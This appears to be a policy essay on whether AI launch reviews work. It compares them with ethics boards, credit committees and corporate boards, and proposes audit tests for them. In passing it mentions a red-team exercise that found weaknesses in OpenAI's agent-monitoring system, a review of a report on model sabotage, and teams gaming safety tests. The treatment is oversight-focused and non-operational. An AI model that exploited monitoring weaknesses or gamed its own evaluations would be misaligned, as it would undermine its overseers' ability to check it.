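The panel's requirements varied considerably in strength. Reviewers of one large project to build AI tutors asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers, whose data the researchers would collect, and whether a system rewarded for keeping students engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The team agreed to design for classrooms with a teacher present, test the tutors on diverse groups of students, and consult experts on educational equity. The first two commitments are specific enough to check later.

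Another team wanted to measure people's stress at work noninvasively. The team acknowledged in its statement that employers or repressive governments might abuse the technology, but offered only a general promise to take privacy seriously. The panel sent the statement back, and the researchers' reply still covered only how they would protect their own data. They eventually promised to explain the importance of the privacy features in every paper they published, which was a real change but would do little to stop an oppressive employer from abusing the technology.

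Both projects count as one proposal sent back and later approved. Only a description of what the researchers agreed to do reveals the difference.

### What the researchers said had changed

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 small grants and heard from 23 projects. Of those who replied, 58% said the review influenced the design of their research. Because there were so few replies, the true share could be from 37% to 77%, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*. The survey left out the six large grants, which received the most scrutiny, so it may have missed some of the biggest changes.

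Of 16 researchers interviewed, only four could name a concrete part of their project that they had changed, and two of those described significant changes. One team was considering reorganising its whole project around privacy. Six others were at an early stage and expected the review to influence them later. Five saw no effect on their design, and one said the panel's comments had come too late because data collection was finished.

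More than half of survey respondents reported an influence, but only a quarter of interviewees could identify one. The two groups were different, and some real influence is hard to name. Still, anyone who asks an AI company's product teams whether the review affects their work should also ask for an example.

The interviews also contain some direct evidence of anticipatory compliance, which is usually hard to see and would not appear in a count of refusals or required changes. One engineer's team knew that a panel would read its statement and didn't want to look foolish, so its members spent two hours thinking of ways their technology could be misused.

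But researchers also learned to tailor their statements to the panel. Many early statements named a danger and then argued that it was unlikely, which made the project look safer without changing it. The organisers then required researchers to say what they would do about each risk. All of the researchers were willing to go through the review again, though 37% of those whose proposals had passed straight away would do so only if they had to. The group was probably friendlier to ethics review than most researchers would be, since some had applied partly because of it.

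By November 2024 the programme had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024), which provides the grants. The panel or the researchers raised the risk of deliberate misuse in 61% of the institute's projects. One team wanted to predict which new chemicals would be toxic, and realised while filling in the form that someone could use the same tool to design poisons. The panel pressed for stronger precautions than the team had offered. The researchers found existing guidance inadequate and returned to the panel for more help, and the panel began writing its own guidance on the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

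According to Stanford HAI, when no feasible precaution is enough, the panel tells the researchers why it thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks, and then informs the funder. Stanford HAI doesn't say how often this has happened, so the only published count of refusals is from the first year, when there were none.

AI conferences review ethics at the end, when the research is finished. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) reports that NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, conditionally accepted several papers in 2021 and rejected one on ethical grounds. By the time of the review, researchers have chosen their data and methods and can often do little except rewrite the paper. Launch reviews also come late. A product team can still add a classifier, but retraining a finished model is expensive, and the company may already have promised the model to customers.

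### How far does the comparison go?

An IRB has legal power that no launch review body has. When the rules apply, a hospital can't go ahead with a study that its IRB has refused, though it may stop one that the IRB has approved. At OpenAI and Anthropic, executives make the final decision on releases. A low refusal rate is therefore more worrying in a launch review, because reviewers may have learned that objecting is pointless.

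IRB members also usually have less to gain from an approval than launch reviewers do. Federal rules require at least one member of an IRB to come from outside the institution, while launch reviewers mostly work for the developer and often own shares in it. Most members of a university board gain little if a particular drug trial goes ahead, but delaying a flagship model could affect everyone reviewing it. Independent boards such as Coast are more like launch reviewers in one respect, because they depend on business from the companies whose studies they review. But Coast had many customers and could have afforded to lose one.

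IRBs also see many more cases. A board that reviews 200 new studies a year can learn from its mistakes and treat similar proposals alike, while a launch review body may see only a few important models a year, each more capable than the last. The rate at which Lidz's boards questioned consent, 88% of reviews, is therefore not a target for AI companies. Most of those studies came from different researchers, some of whom had probably never faced that board before. Launch reviews see the same few product teams repeatedly, so those teams should need fewer corrections.

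Launch reviewers have one advantage over IRBs, because they judge a finished model rather than a plan. If they doubt a test result, they can ask someone to rerun the test before they decide. IRB members usually have to take the researcher's word for what has happened so far. Coast's members, for example, had only a written description of a device that didn't exist.

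## What do credit committees and company boards show about dissent?

The evidence that a second approval prevents harm is better for bank loans than for medical research. At one European bank, defaults fell by more than half on mortgages that needed a risk manager's consent, although the risk managers approved about 80% of the applications they saw. Some credit committees and company boards refuse proposals far less often than those risk managers did, and boards rarely record a split vote. Their members do question and change proposals, but mostly before the vote.

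### How a credit committee decides

A bank's loan officer finds customers, collects information about them and proposes loans. Banks commonly base part of loan officers' pay on how much they lend, so an officer has a personal interest in getting each loan approved. A credit committee gives other people a say in the decision.

*The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) describes the credit committees at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that makes unsecured loans to very small businesses. The loans average less than $1,300, and the customers have no audited accounts. To estimate a restaurant's sales, a loan officer might count the tables served at lunchtime and multiply by the average price of a meal, and nobody else can easily check the result. The officer who collected the information sits on the committee with the branch manager, who is the officer's boss, and one or two credit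 specialists.

The committee can approve the loan, change its size or length, or refuse it. If the members can't agree, they can pass the application to a regional manager or send the officer out for more information. Both options are expensive, since a regional manager's basic wage is at least four times an officer's. Committee members earn bonuses that rise with the number, size and repayment of the branch's loans, so they all gain from lending more, as long as customers repay.

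In a sample of 335 applications, BancaMia's committees spent less than five minutes on the average case. They refused only one of the 298 applications they decided, but changed the size of most loans they approved (70% or 92%, depending on which of the study's figures is right). The average change was $266, about 17% of the average request, with increases and cuts nearly cancelling out.

Refusals were rare partly because officers anticipated what the committee would accept, dropping weak applicants early and advising risky ones to ask for less. BancaMia discards its information on applicants who never reach a committee, so nobody can count them.

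### What changed when a score was coming

In 2010 BancaMia hired consultants to build a credit score, a statistical estimate of how likely a customer is to default, using only information already in the application. Paravisini and Schoar tested it for four months in eight branches. As each discussion began, a research assistant in the room used a random number generator to decide whether the committee would see the score, and when.

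| | No score | Score from the start | Score after a first decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 335 | 563 | 523 |
| Average time spent | 4.7 minutes | 5.1 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Committee reached a decision | 89% | 93% | 95% |
| Refusals, as a share of decisions | 0.3% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

Paravisini and Schoar found that the score reduced the share of undecided cases by about 42%, after allowing for differences between the applications. Committees referred roughly half as many applications to regional managers. They also spent 16% more time per application, and most of the extra time went to the difficult ones.

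The committees in the last column had to reach a first, non-binding decision before seeing the score, knowing that it would appear immediately afterwards. At that point they had the same information as committees with no score, but they reached a decision 3.9 percentage points more often. Once they saw the score, the gain rose to 5.2 points. So about three-quarters of the improvement came before they saw the score, and they almost never reversed a first decision.

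The experiment can't show why expecting a score had this effect. Nobody's pay depended on the score, but members may have worked harder because their colleagues would soon see it and it could embarrass them. Or they may have felt safer deciding because they could point to the score if the loan went bad. They may also have found it easier to commit to a first decision because it was non-binding.

The experiment found no clear change in defaults, so it doesn't show that reaching more decisions meant reaching better ones. When Paravisini and Schoar compared the eight branches with similar ones elsewhere, they found that defaults had fallen by 1.2 percentage points, from a base of about 9.5%, without any drop in lending. That result is encouraging but statistically weak.

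### Mortgages that needed a risk manager's approval

At BancaMia, the people who propose loans and those who approve them earn similar bonuses. Tobias Berg's *Playing the devil's advocate* (2014) studies a large European bank that deliberately gave these two roles opposing interests. The bank paid loan officers by volume, while risk managers earned a fixed salary and were blamed if too many loans defaulted.

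Berg had data on about 76,000 mortgage applications from February 2008 to September 2011. The bank's computer rated each customer, with 1 the best, and compared the loan with the property's value. At first, only loans larger than the property's value needed a risk manager's approval. In May 2009 the bank extended this rule to some smaller loans, mainly those for 90–100% of the property's value to customers rated 6 to 8. Loan officers could still approve such loans to customers rated 5 without a risk manager.

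The table shows how many loans in that 90–100% band defaulted within two years.

| Customer's rating | Loans before May 2009 | Loans from May 2009 | Risk manager's approval required from May 2009? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.4% | 4.4% | No |
| 6 | 14.2% | 2.5% | Yes |
| 7 | 17.4% | 3.5% | Yes |
| 8 | 16.0% | 4.8% | Yes |

Defaults fell in every row, partly because the economy was improving, but they fell more for customers rated 6 (by about four-fifths) than for those rated 5 (by about half). After the change, customers rated 6 defaulted less often than customers with the better rating of 5, which is hard to explain unless the risk managers made a difference. Berg estimated that their involvement reduced defaults by more than 50%. He got similar results from comparing loans before and after the change and from comparing loans on either side of the line.

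Loan officers could have biased the second comparison by adjusting a customer's figures to avoid the risk managers. When Berg used the figures each officer had first entered, the estimated effect shrank slightly, from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points, and became less certain.

The risk managers don't seem to have known more than the loan officers. They worked in one city, never spoke to customers and relied on the documents the officers sent them. If their advantage had been experience, they should have helped inexperienced officers most, but the effect was about the same for all officers. Berg therefore attributes the effect to their incentives. In one case, the applicants wanted to buy an old house that clearly needed refurbishment, and their plan left out the cost. A loan officer paid by volume had a reason to overlook this, but the risk manager refused the loan.

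This is the closest evidence available that a second approval improves outcomes, as opposed to paperwork.

### Did the refusals do the work?

Refusals could explain the whole improvement only if the risk managers were very good at choosing which loans to refuse. They turned down about a fifth of applications. For refusals alone to halve the default rate, the refused loans would have to be three times as risky as the average application (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1). If they were only twice as risky, refusing them would cut the default rate by a quarter, and something else would have to explain the rest of the improvement.

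Berg doesn't measure how much of the improvement came from refusals and how much from changed terms or behaviour. The risk managers could formally only accept or refuse a loan, so the study has no count of changed loans. In a rough calculation, he attributes the whole improvement to loans the bank didn't make.

But in slides for a May 2014 conference in Chicago, Berg suggested that behaviour mattered a great deal. He compared risk managers with the devil's advocate, who argued against proposed saints in the Catholic Church. The Church rarely rejected a candidate, he wrote, because the advocate's presence was enough to "enforce appropriate behavior". In the bank, loan officers may have stopped submitting weak applications, or persuaded risky customers to borrow less. This is plausible because BancaMia's officers did both, but Berg's data would not include applications that officers never entered.

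The 80% approval rate also partly reflected an implicit commitment by risk managers to accept a certain share of applications, which stopped them from protecting themselves by refusing everything. A launch review body might have a similar understanding with its product teams, and its approval rate would then partly reflect that understanding.

DeYoung (2014), in *Session on "Risk Management"*, discussed Berg's study at the same conference and wasn't surprised that defaults fell. He asked how the rule had affected the bank's earnings and growth. He also noted that the bank introduced the rule when mortgage defaults were very high, and that it might not be worthwhile in good times. A bank can always reduce defaults by turning away good customers along with bad ones. Berg thinks the refused loans would very likely have lost money, but this depends on the same rough calculation.

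Requiring a second approval can also lead people to make their proposals look better than they are. Brown, Schaller and colleagues found that internal control in small business lending led loan officers to propose inflated credit ratings for their clients (*Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, 2015). Berg, Puri and Rocholl examined almost 250,000 loan applications and found widespread manipulation by officers paid by volume, even where the rating used only hard facts such as income (*Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, 2020). Product teams that run their own safety tests can similarly choose easier tests or stop testing once they get a good result.

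### What boards do before they vote

Company boards keep their discussions private, but Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011), in *What do Boards Really Do?*, obtained complete minutes from 11 Israeli companies. The government owned nine of them outright and about half of the other two. The minutes covered 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings over a year at each company between 2007 and 2009, and recorded what every participant said. The chief executive could not be a director but attended nearly every meeting.

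| What the board did | How often |
|---|---|
| Rejected the chief executive's proposal, wholly or partly | 2.5% of decisions |
| Split its vote | 3.3% of decisions |
| Chose between two or more options | 1% of decisions |
| Asked for more information or an update | 8% of items discussed |
| Changed a proposal or started something itself | 8.1% of items discussed |

In 63% of meetings, directors on these boards did at least one thing that a passive board would not: they asked for information, took an initiative or departed from the chief executive's proposal. The boards look almost as compliant as BancaMia's committees if judged only by their votes. They differed widely in how often they asked for more information, from 1% of items at one board to 21% at another.

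Two of the boards had to approve expensive early-retirement plans. One board asked about the cost, received a single total from the chief executive with no breakdown, and approved the plan almost at once. The other received a detailed breakdown but still asked how the company would decide who could retire early and what kinds of staff it would hire instead. It waited until the next meeting for the answers, then approved the plan. A table of votes would show only that both boards agreed with the chief executive.

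The boards were sometimes more active on less important matters. They departed from the chief executive's proposal in 4.5% of decisions on personnel and benefits but only 1% of decisions on business issues. One board spent two meetings discussing which employees should get a company car, and wrote a new policy. When another company had to replace a major strategic partner, the chief executive chose the new one and told the board afterwards, and the directors voted only on the legal papers. Anthropic's directors also learn about ordinary release decisions after they are made.

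These findings are weaker evidence for review than Berg's, because Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach did not test whether the directors' questions led to better decisions. Directors of government companies also receive only a small fee per meeting and own no shares in the company. The study suggests that such boards can be more active than their voting records show, but it is not evidence that they are effective.

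### Why a unanimous vote may hide disagreement

Two other boards in the Israeli study each thought their chief executive's proposed budget was much too large. One demanded a new budget with deep cuts. At the other company, the chief executive replied that he would regard interference with his budget as close to a vote of no confidence. The board then approved the budget, so its vote, unlike the first board's, does not show that the directors objected.

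The same thing happened among the directors. They often disagreed during a discussion, but in many cases the minority then voted with the majority even though nobody had clearly changed their mind.

Concern for reputation is one likely reason committees hide disagreement. *On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2007) presents a mathematical model of a committee whose members want to make a good decision and to appear well informed to outsiders. Well-informed experts should tend to agree, so an open split suggests that some members are badly informed. In the model, members therefore share what they know in private and present a united front in public.

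The model also predicts that such a committee will find the unconventional choice more attractive, because outsiders will assume it had good reasons. At an AI company the unconventional choice is usually to stop a launch. This might slightly encourage reviewers to block one, but I̶ 

commercial pressure to launch is probably much stronger.

Reviewers may vote unanimously because the proposal was good from the start, because they improved it until nobody objected, or because the objectors gave up, and the vote alone doesn't show which. A split vote, such as the Axon ethics board's eight-to-four, is more informative because it shows that members felt free to disagree on the record. In the Israeli boardrooms, each extra director present raised the likelihood of a split vote by 28%, so unanimity among three reviewers means less than unanimity among twelve.

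Some objections never reach a vote, as probably happened with the OpenAI testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update. Public announcements can also hide a review body's influence. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found that at least two of the four chief executives who left or were leaving during their study did so under pressure from the board, although the departures may have looked voluntary. In one case, directors had told the chief executive more than once that they wanted to replace him, and the company then announced that he had accepted a new job and thanked him for his contribution. Similarly, when a product team says it has decided to rework a model, its reviewers may have pressed it to do so.

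### What carries over to an AI launch

The most useful lesson from the mortgage study is that a reviewer can help without knowing more than the proposer, as long as the reviewer has a different interest and the power to refuse. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks that power. Launch reviewers who own shares in the developer also have interests closer to those of BancaMia's committee members than to those of a risk manager on a fixed salary. Berg's result is therefore a reason to expect some benefit from an independent launch review with a veto, but a weaker reason to trust the reviews that most developers have now.

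The Colombian experiment suggests an easy improvement. A developer could ask its reviewers to write down a provisional decision before they see an outside tester's results, while telling them that the results are coming. If the reviewers behave like the credit committees, they will examine the developer's own evidence more carefully. This might not work, because a launch review takes far longer than five minutes and its members may already be working as hard as they can.

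The size of the benefit in lending doesn't carry over to AI launch reviews. A bank makes thousands of similar loans, and within two years it knows which ones have defaulted. A researcher would need about 900 loans with a second approval and 900 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in defaults from 5% to 2.5%. A developer that launched ten major models a year would need 180 years to reach that many cases, and its later models would have little in common with the first ones.

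The outcomes differ even more. One bad mortgage costs a bank part of one loan, and the bank can learn from it. The worst harms from an AI model are rare and could be enormous, so reviewers may approve dangerous models for years before anything happens. Developers see smaller failures, such as successful jailbreaks, unauthorised actions by agents and updates they have to withdraw. Counting these would help, though a review that prevents common faults may miss a rare and catastrophic one.

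Microsoft is better placed than most developers to try a study like Berg's, because its Sensitive Uses programme handles hundreds of submissions a year. If the company changed the rule for which products need that review, it could compare later incidents among products just inside and just outside the new boundary. It would also have to record teams' original product descriptions, as the bank did with its loan officers' figures, in case teams changed the descriptions to avoid the review.

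## How could an auditor tell a real review from a rubber stamp?

An auditor with full access to a developer's records could usually tell a real launch review from a rubber stamp by comparing what product teams asked to release with what the company released, then finding out who caused each difference. No outsider is known to have done this for an AI developer. Laws and voluntary agreements increasingly give outsiders a company's assessment of a model's risks, but they rarely require the company to show what its reviewers advised.

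### What OpenAI's safety committee has disclosed

In November 2025, Zico Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had ever halted or changed a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. OpenAI said in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee had examined the safety results for its o1 model and the criteria for judging whether it was fit to launch, but did not say whether the committee had asked for any changes.

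Kolter's silence isn't evidence that the committee is a rubber stamp, because a chair who always declines to answer would do so whether the committee had stopped five releases or none. But outsiders still know roughly as little as they did in 2025, when Nathan Calvin of the policy nonprofit Encode said nobody yet knew whether OpenAI's new safety commitments would matter in practice or remain words on paper.

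The committee does not appear to have answered the question since. OpenAI has become more open about individual releases, but press reports on its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra don't mention the committee. In August 2026 a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration that it planned to delay Astra, so officials may know more about such decisions than the public does.

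### Submissions, versions and dates

An auditor should start by listing every submission, including those that teams withdrew. The review body's own list leaves out launches that bypassed review, so the auditor can make a second list from release notes, price lists and records of which models run on the company's servers. Comparing the two lists shows which products on sale skipped review and which submissions have not led to a product because they were refused, withdrawn or are still waiting.

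Product teams can defeat this test by settling everything privately with reviewers before submitting. The company should therefore open a file when a team first contacts the reviewers, much as American court administrators count the government's draft surveillance requests. A team can also split one risky launch into several updates, each too small to need review, so the auditor should examine a sample of the exempt releases.

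Next, the auditor compares each proposal with the released version, checking the date, users, features and safeguards. The easiest way for a team to cheat is to ask for more than it wants. A team that wants to launch in ten countries can propose thirty and let the reviewers remove twenty, so the records would show a large change even though the team got what it wanted. Planning documents written before the submission would usually expose this, because engineers and salespeople would have prepared for only ten countries.

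Reviewers should decide after the test results are in and before the company commits to a launch. Suppose Alder, the invented AI company, signs a contract on 10 February to supply a model from 3 March, and its reviewers meet on 27 February. A refusal would break the contract, unless it lets Alder postpone delivery. Companies have to plan ahead, so the early signing doesn't prove that the meeting was a formality. The auditor should look for a postponement clause, and for any earlier launch on which the company used one.

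Alder could make its dates look better by approving the model "in principle" in January, before anyone finished testing it. The auditor therefore needs to check which results existed when the reviewers decided. File histories are more reliable for this than the date typed on a memo.

### Conditions, dissent and interviews

For each condition, the auditor should find proof that the company met it before launch, and rerun the test where possible. A condition counts as evidence of a real review only if it was specific, new to the product team and capable of stopping the release. If Alder's classifier had to stop 95% of requests for attack code, the auditor would want the list of requests, the classifier's answers and the name of the person who accepted the result.

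A company can pass a launch review by writing conditions that nobody could fail, replacing the test questions with easier ones, or granting a waiver the night before launch. The auditor should ask for every waiver and amended condition. Some months after launch, the auditor should also check that any safeguards the review required are still switched on, because those that annoy customers may not last long once the reviewers have moved on.

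The auditor also needs to read the objections and the replies to them. A good reply addresses the objection, for instance with a new test result, or explains why the decision-maker accepted the risk. Merely acknowledging the objection is not enough. Drafts matter too, because a manager may have softened an objection before the decision-makers saw it. Two people told reporters that this happened with Google's Bard.

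Reviewers can easily stage dissent by recording a few mild objections that already have good answers and discussing the serious ones by telephone. A company may also copy its lawyers into sensitive messages and then claim they are legally privileged. An honest company's records can have gaps too, because staff who know an auditor will read their doubts may stop writing them down.

Separate interviews can fill some of these gaps. The auditor would ask the reviewers which changes they caused, and the product staff which changes they had already planned, before either group hears the other's answers. If both groups credit the review with the same change, it probably came from the review. If the reviewers claim nine changes and the product staff credit them with only two, the auditor should go back to the dated documents.

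The company can coach its staff or offer only its happiest employees for interviews, so the auditor should choose interviewees from the records and include former employees. Combining documents with interviews has some precedent. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage by its models, Anthropic supplied existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR tried to mark each conclusion that relied on non-public evidence.

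### A planted flawed case

The most direct test is to submit something the reviewers ought to stop, as American investigators did when they sent a fake medical study to three ethics boards. An AI company's reviewers would hardly be fooled by a fake flagship model, but the auditor could alter the papers for a minor update, for example by putting results from an earlier version of the model on one page of the test report. A reviewer who read carefully would notice that the version numbers didn't match.

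An auditor could learn a lot from a few releases with deliberately planted faults. If there were three, a body that catches half of such faults would catch all three only one time in eight, and a rubber stamp would catch none. But someone senior has to authorise each test and be ready to stop the release if the reviewers approve it, and that person could warn the reviewers. The company might also prefer a fault that nobody could miss. The auditor should therefore choose the fault and tell as few people as possible. Reviewers will also be unusually alert for a while after learning of a test, so the auditor shouldn't run tests on a schedule.

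AI developers already accept similar tests of their software. METR's *Updates* lists a three-week exercise, published in October 2026, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic earlier in the year. Deceiving colleagues is more awkward than attacking software, and doing it often might damage the trust reviewers need, so once or twice a year seems reasonable.

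### Twenty submissions at Alder

Suppose Alder's review body receives 20 submissions in a year. It approves 8 unchanged and 9 with one condition each, and refuses 1. Product teams withdraw the other 2. Alder announces that it approved 94% of the cases it decided (17 of 18). An auditor then goes through the files.

| Outcome | Submissions | What the auditor finds | Releases the review changed |
|---|---|---|---|
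| Approved unchanged | 8 | Alder released them as proposed | 0 |
| Approved with a condition | 9 | Teams had already planned to meet 4 of the 9 conditions | 5 |
| Refused | 1 | Alder never released it | 1 |
| Withdrawn | 2 | Both teams gave up after reviewers objected | 2 |
| Total | 20 | | 8 |

The review changed 8 of 20 planned releases (40%), so it isn't a rubber stamp, although a 94% approval rate might have suggested one.

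The announced approval rate could come from a review that changed anywhere from 5% to 60% of releases. If the teams had already planned all nine conditions and withdrew their two proposals for commercial reasons, the review changed only 1 release in 20, the one it refused. If every condition was new and both withdrawals followed objections, it changed 12. Even the lower figure assumes that the refusal changed the outcome, and the team may have wanted an excuse to drop the product.

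The auditor may also find that Alder released two products without review. The share of releases that the review changed then falls to 8 of 22, or 36%, but how those two products bypassed review matters more than the lower percentage.

Eight changes are weaker evidence of a real review if they all concern minor products. Alder might have made three important launches that year, all among the eight approved unchanged. The auditor should report those three separately and examine them most closely, starting with any objections. The auditor should also check whether the refused product returned under another name, and whether some of the eight teams whose launches were approved unchanged had fixed faults in advance because they expected the reviewers to find them. Such fixes are a real effect of the review, but they are hard to date, so the auditor shouldn't count them without a document showing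 why the team made them.

### What can outsiders require?

Three laws or official codes bear on launch reviews: California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and New York's RAISE Act. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence and Anthropic's arrangement with evaluators are voluntary.

| Arrangement | Duty to assess risk | Duty to keep or show the release decision |
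|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Large developers publish a safety framework, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model | The framework must describe how assessments enter into release decisions, but the company need not publish what reviewers advised |
| EU code | Signatories assess and reduce serious risks, and report to the EU's AI Office | The report must explain how the company decided to proceed |
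| RAISE Act | Close to California's, after amendments | Little beyond California's |
| White House Accord | Companies promise internal controls and outside audits | It depends on standards due in 2027 |
| Evaluators at Anthropic | Evaluators assess risks and publish their findings | Evaluators may follow release decisions, but no standard governs what they report |

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. If a framework promises that a safety group will review each major model, skipping the review could break the law. The attorney general could presumably demand internal records to check whether a review took place, but ordinary readers can't. Developers must also keep whatever they remove from their published documents for five years, but that rule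 doesn't cover a reviewer's memo that was never part of a published document.

The law protects safety staff who report serious dangers or violations, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to do so internally. These reports may be more useful than the published summaries, because an employee who saw the company ignore a review would know which records an auditor should request.

Europe's code comes closest to covering the release decision. A company that signs it must explain to the AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable, how it decided to go ahead and whether outside experts influenced the decision. It must also keep track of the key decisions in its risk assessment so that it can show them on request. The AI Office could use this information for several of the tests above. But the public gets at most a summary, and a company can truthfully describe how it decided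 without listing the proposals it refused or the objections it overruled.

New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill that would have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing the bill in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with legislators on amendments that removed both provisions and brought it closer to California's law. The amended law is due to take effect in January 2027. The removal of the ban matters more here than the removal of the record-keeping requirement, because the ban would have given a regulator a reason to ask for release decisions.

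President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes it as voluntary, with protections including internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) lists similar terms. Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and that minimum standards for internal controls were due a month later.

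The six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) may therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. If the standards cover only technical safeguards, an auditor could approve a company's controls without opening a launch file. Microsoft isn't one of the six, although its hundreds of reviews a year would give an auditor the most material to examine.

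Courts can sometimes obtain records that regulators don't publish. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. OpenAI faced a wrongful-death lawsuit in 2025 over a teenager's conversations with ChatGPT. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that new AI laws should not weaken this kind of liability, and agrees that it is vital but not enough on its own. Lawsuits usually come after someone has been hurt and concern releases that went wrong, so they won't produce a fair sample of a company's decisions.

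### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluators could run most of the tests without a new law. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) that such evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. They could follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys models, speak directly to staff and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

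An auditor who is present early has a large advantage. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model misses dangers that arise during internal use, and that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to become an embedded evaluator. The argument also applies to launch reviews. An evaluator who copies a product team's plan in January doesn't have to trust a version the company produces in June, so the team would find it much harder to present a safeguard it had already planned as the reviewers' idea.

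In October Anthropic gave this kind of access to a team from METR. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six received company equipment and workspace. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

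METR had been working there since August on a different question, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it and held about fifteen interviews. The same effort would allow well over a week of one person's time for each of Alder's 20 submissions. A release audit is therefore feasible for a company of Anthropic's size, and probably for its evaluators.

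METR's work also shows what an auditor can learn from private documents. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. Using numbers from the private report, METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

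In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In an earlier review, METR (2026) had concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence. Both disagreements were published with Anthropic's cooperation, which shows that METR is willing to criticise a developer that gives it access.

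However, they concern the quality of Anthropic's risk assessments, and an evaluator could judge a risk report excellent without knowing whether it had changed a launch. METR's publications up to November 2026 include reviews of risk reports and tests of models before release, but none of the titles describes an audit of a release decision.

Payment can also compromise an evaluator's independence. METR took no payment for its research assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consultancy that also helps businesses adopt AI, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't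 own shares in the companies they evaluate. That removes one conflict of interest, but a paid evaluator may still want its contract renewed.

### Should companies publish only the counts?

Companies have some good reasons to keep launch reviews confidential. Readers of a file on a blocked model might learn how to make the model produce something dangerous. Competitors could learn a company's plans from its proposed launch dates, and reviewers may speak more freely if nobody will publish what they say.

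Anthropic adds that some information could help other developers move faster, and it used this argument to redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its research assessment. A committee of the British Parliament asked for the full report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. In a reply with the same title, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), asked to see the report in confidence and set a deadline of 11 December.

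None of these reasons is a strong objection to publishing counts like the surveillance court's, along with the number of conditions that product teams had not already planned. Attackers would learn nothing useful from those numbers, and competitors would learn very little.

Small numbers are harder to keep anonymous. If OpenAI's committee disclosed one delay in a year with four major releases, people would quickly guess which release it was. A total covering several years would make guessing harder, though probably not impossible. If people did identify the release, OpenAI would probably face some embarrassment and a few awkward questions from customers, which it already accepted when it announced that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed its tests.

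A more serious weakness of counts is that a company can improve them without improving its review. Once people treat a low number of conditions as a bad sign, reviewers can add trivial ones. Alder could also truthfully announce nine conditions when its reviewers had thought of only five. An auditor who has read the files should therefore confirm that the list is complete and that each condition was new to the product team. If the company redacts anything, METR's agreement with Anthropic is a useful model. It allows METR to disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended significantly on that material.

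In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) draws on METR's investigations to argue that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators as well as the companies. She also thinks talk of auditing is partly premature, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify.

Her objection applies less to release decisions. An auditor can use dated documents to check whether reviewers asked for a classifier before the engineers planned one, even if judging whether a model is safe is an unsolved scientific problem. Her worry about friendly evaluators does apply. Publishing two or three complete launch files a year would partly address it, if the auditor chose the files and they were released once the models were obsolete.
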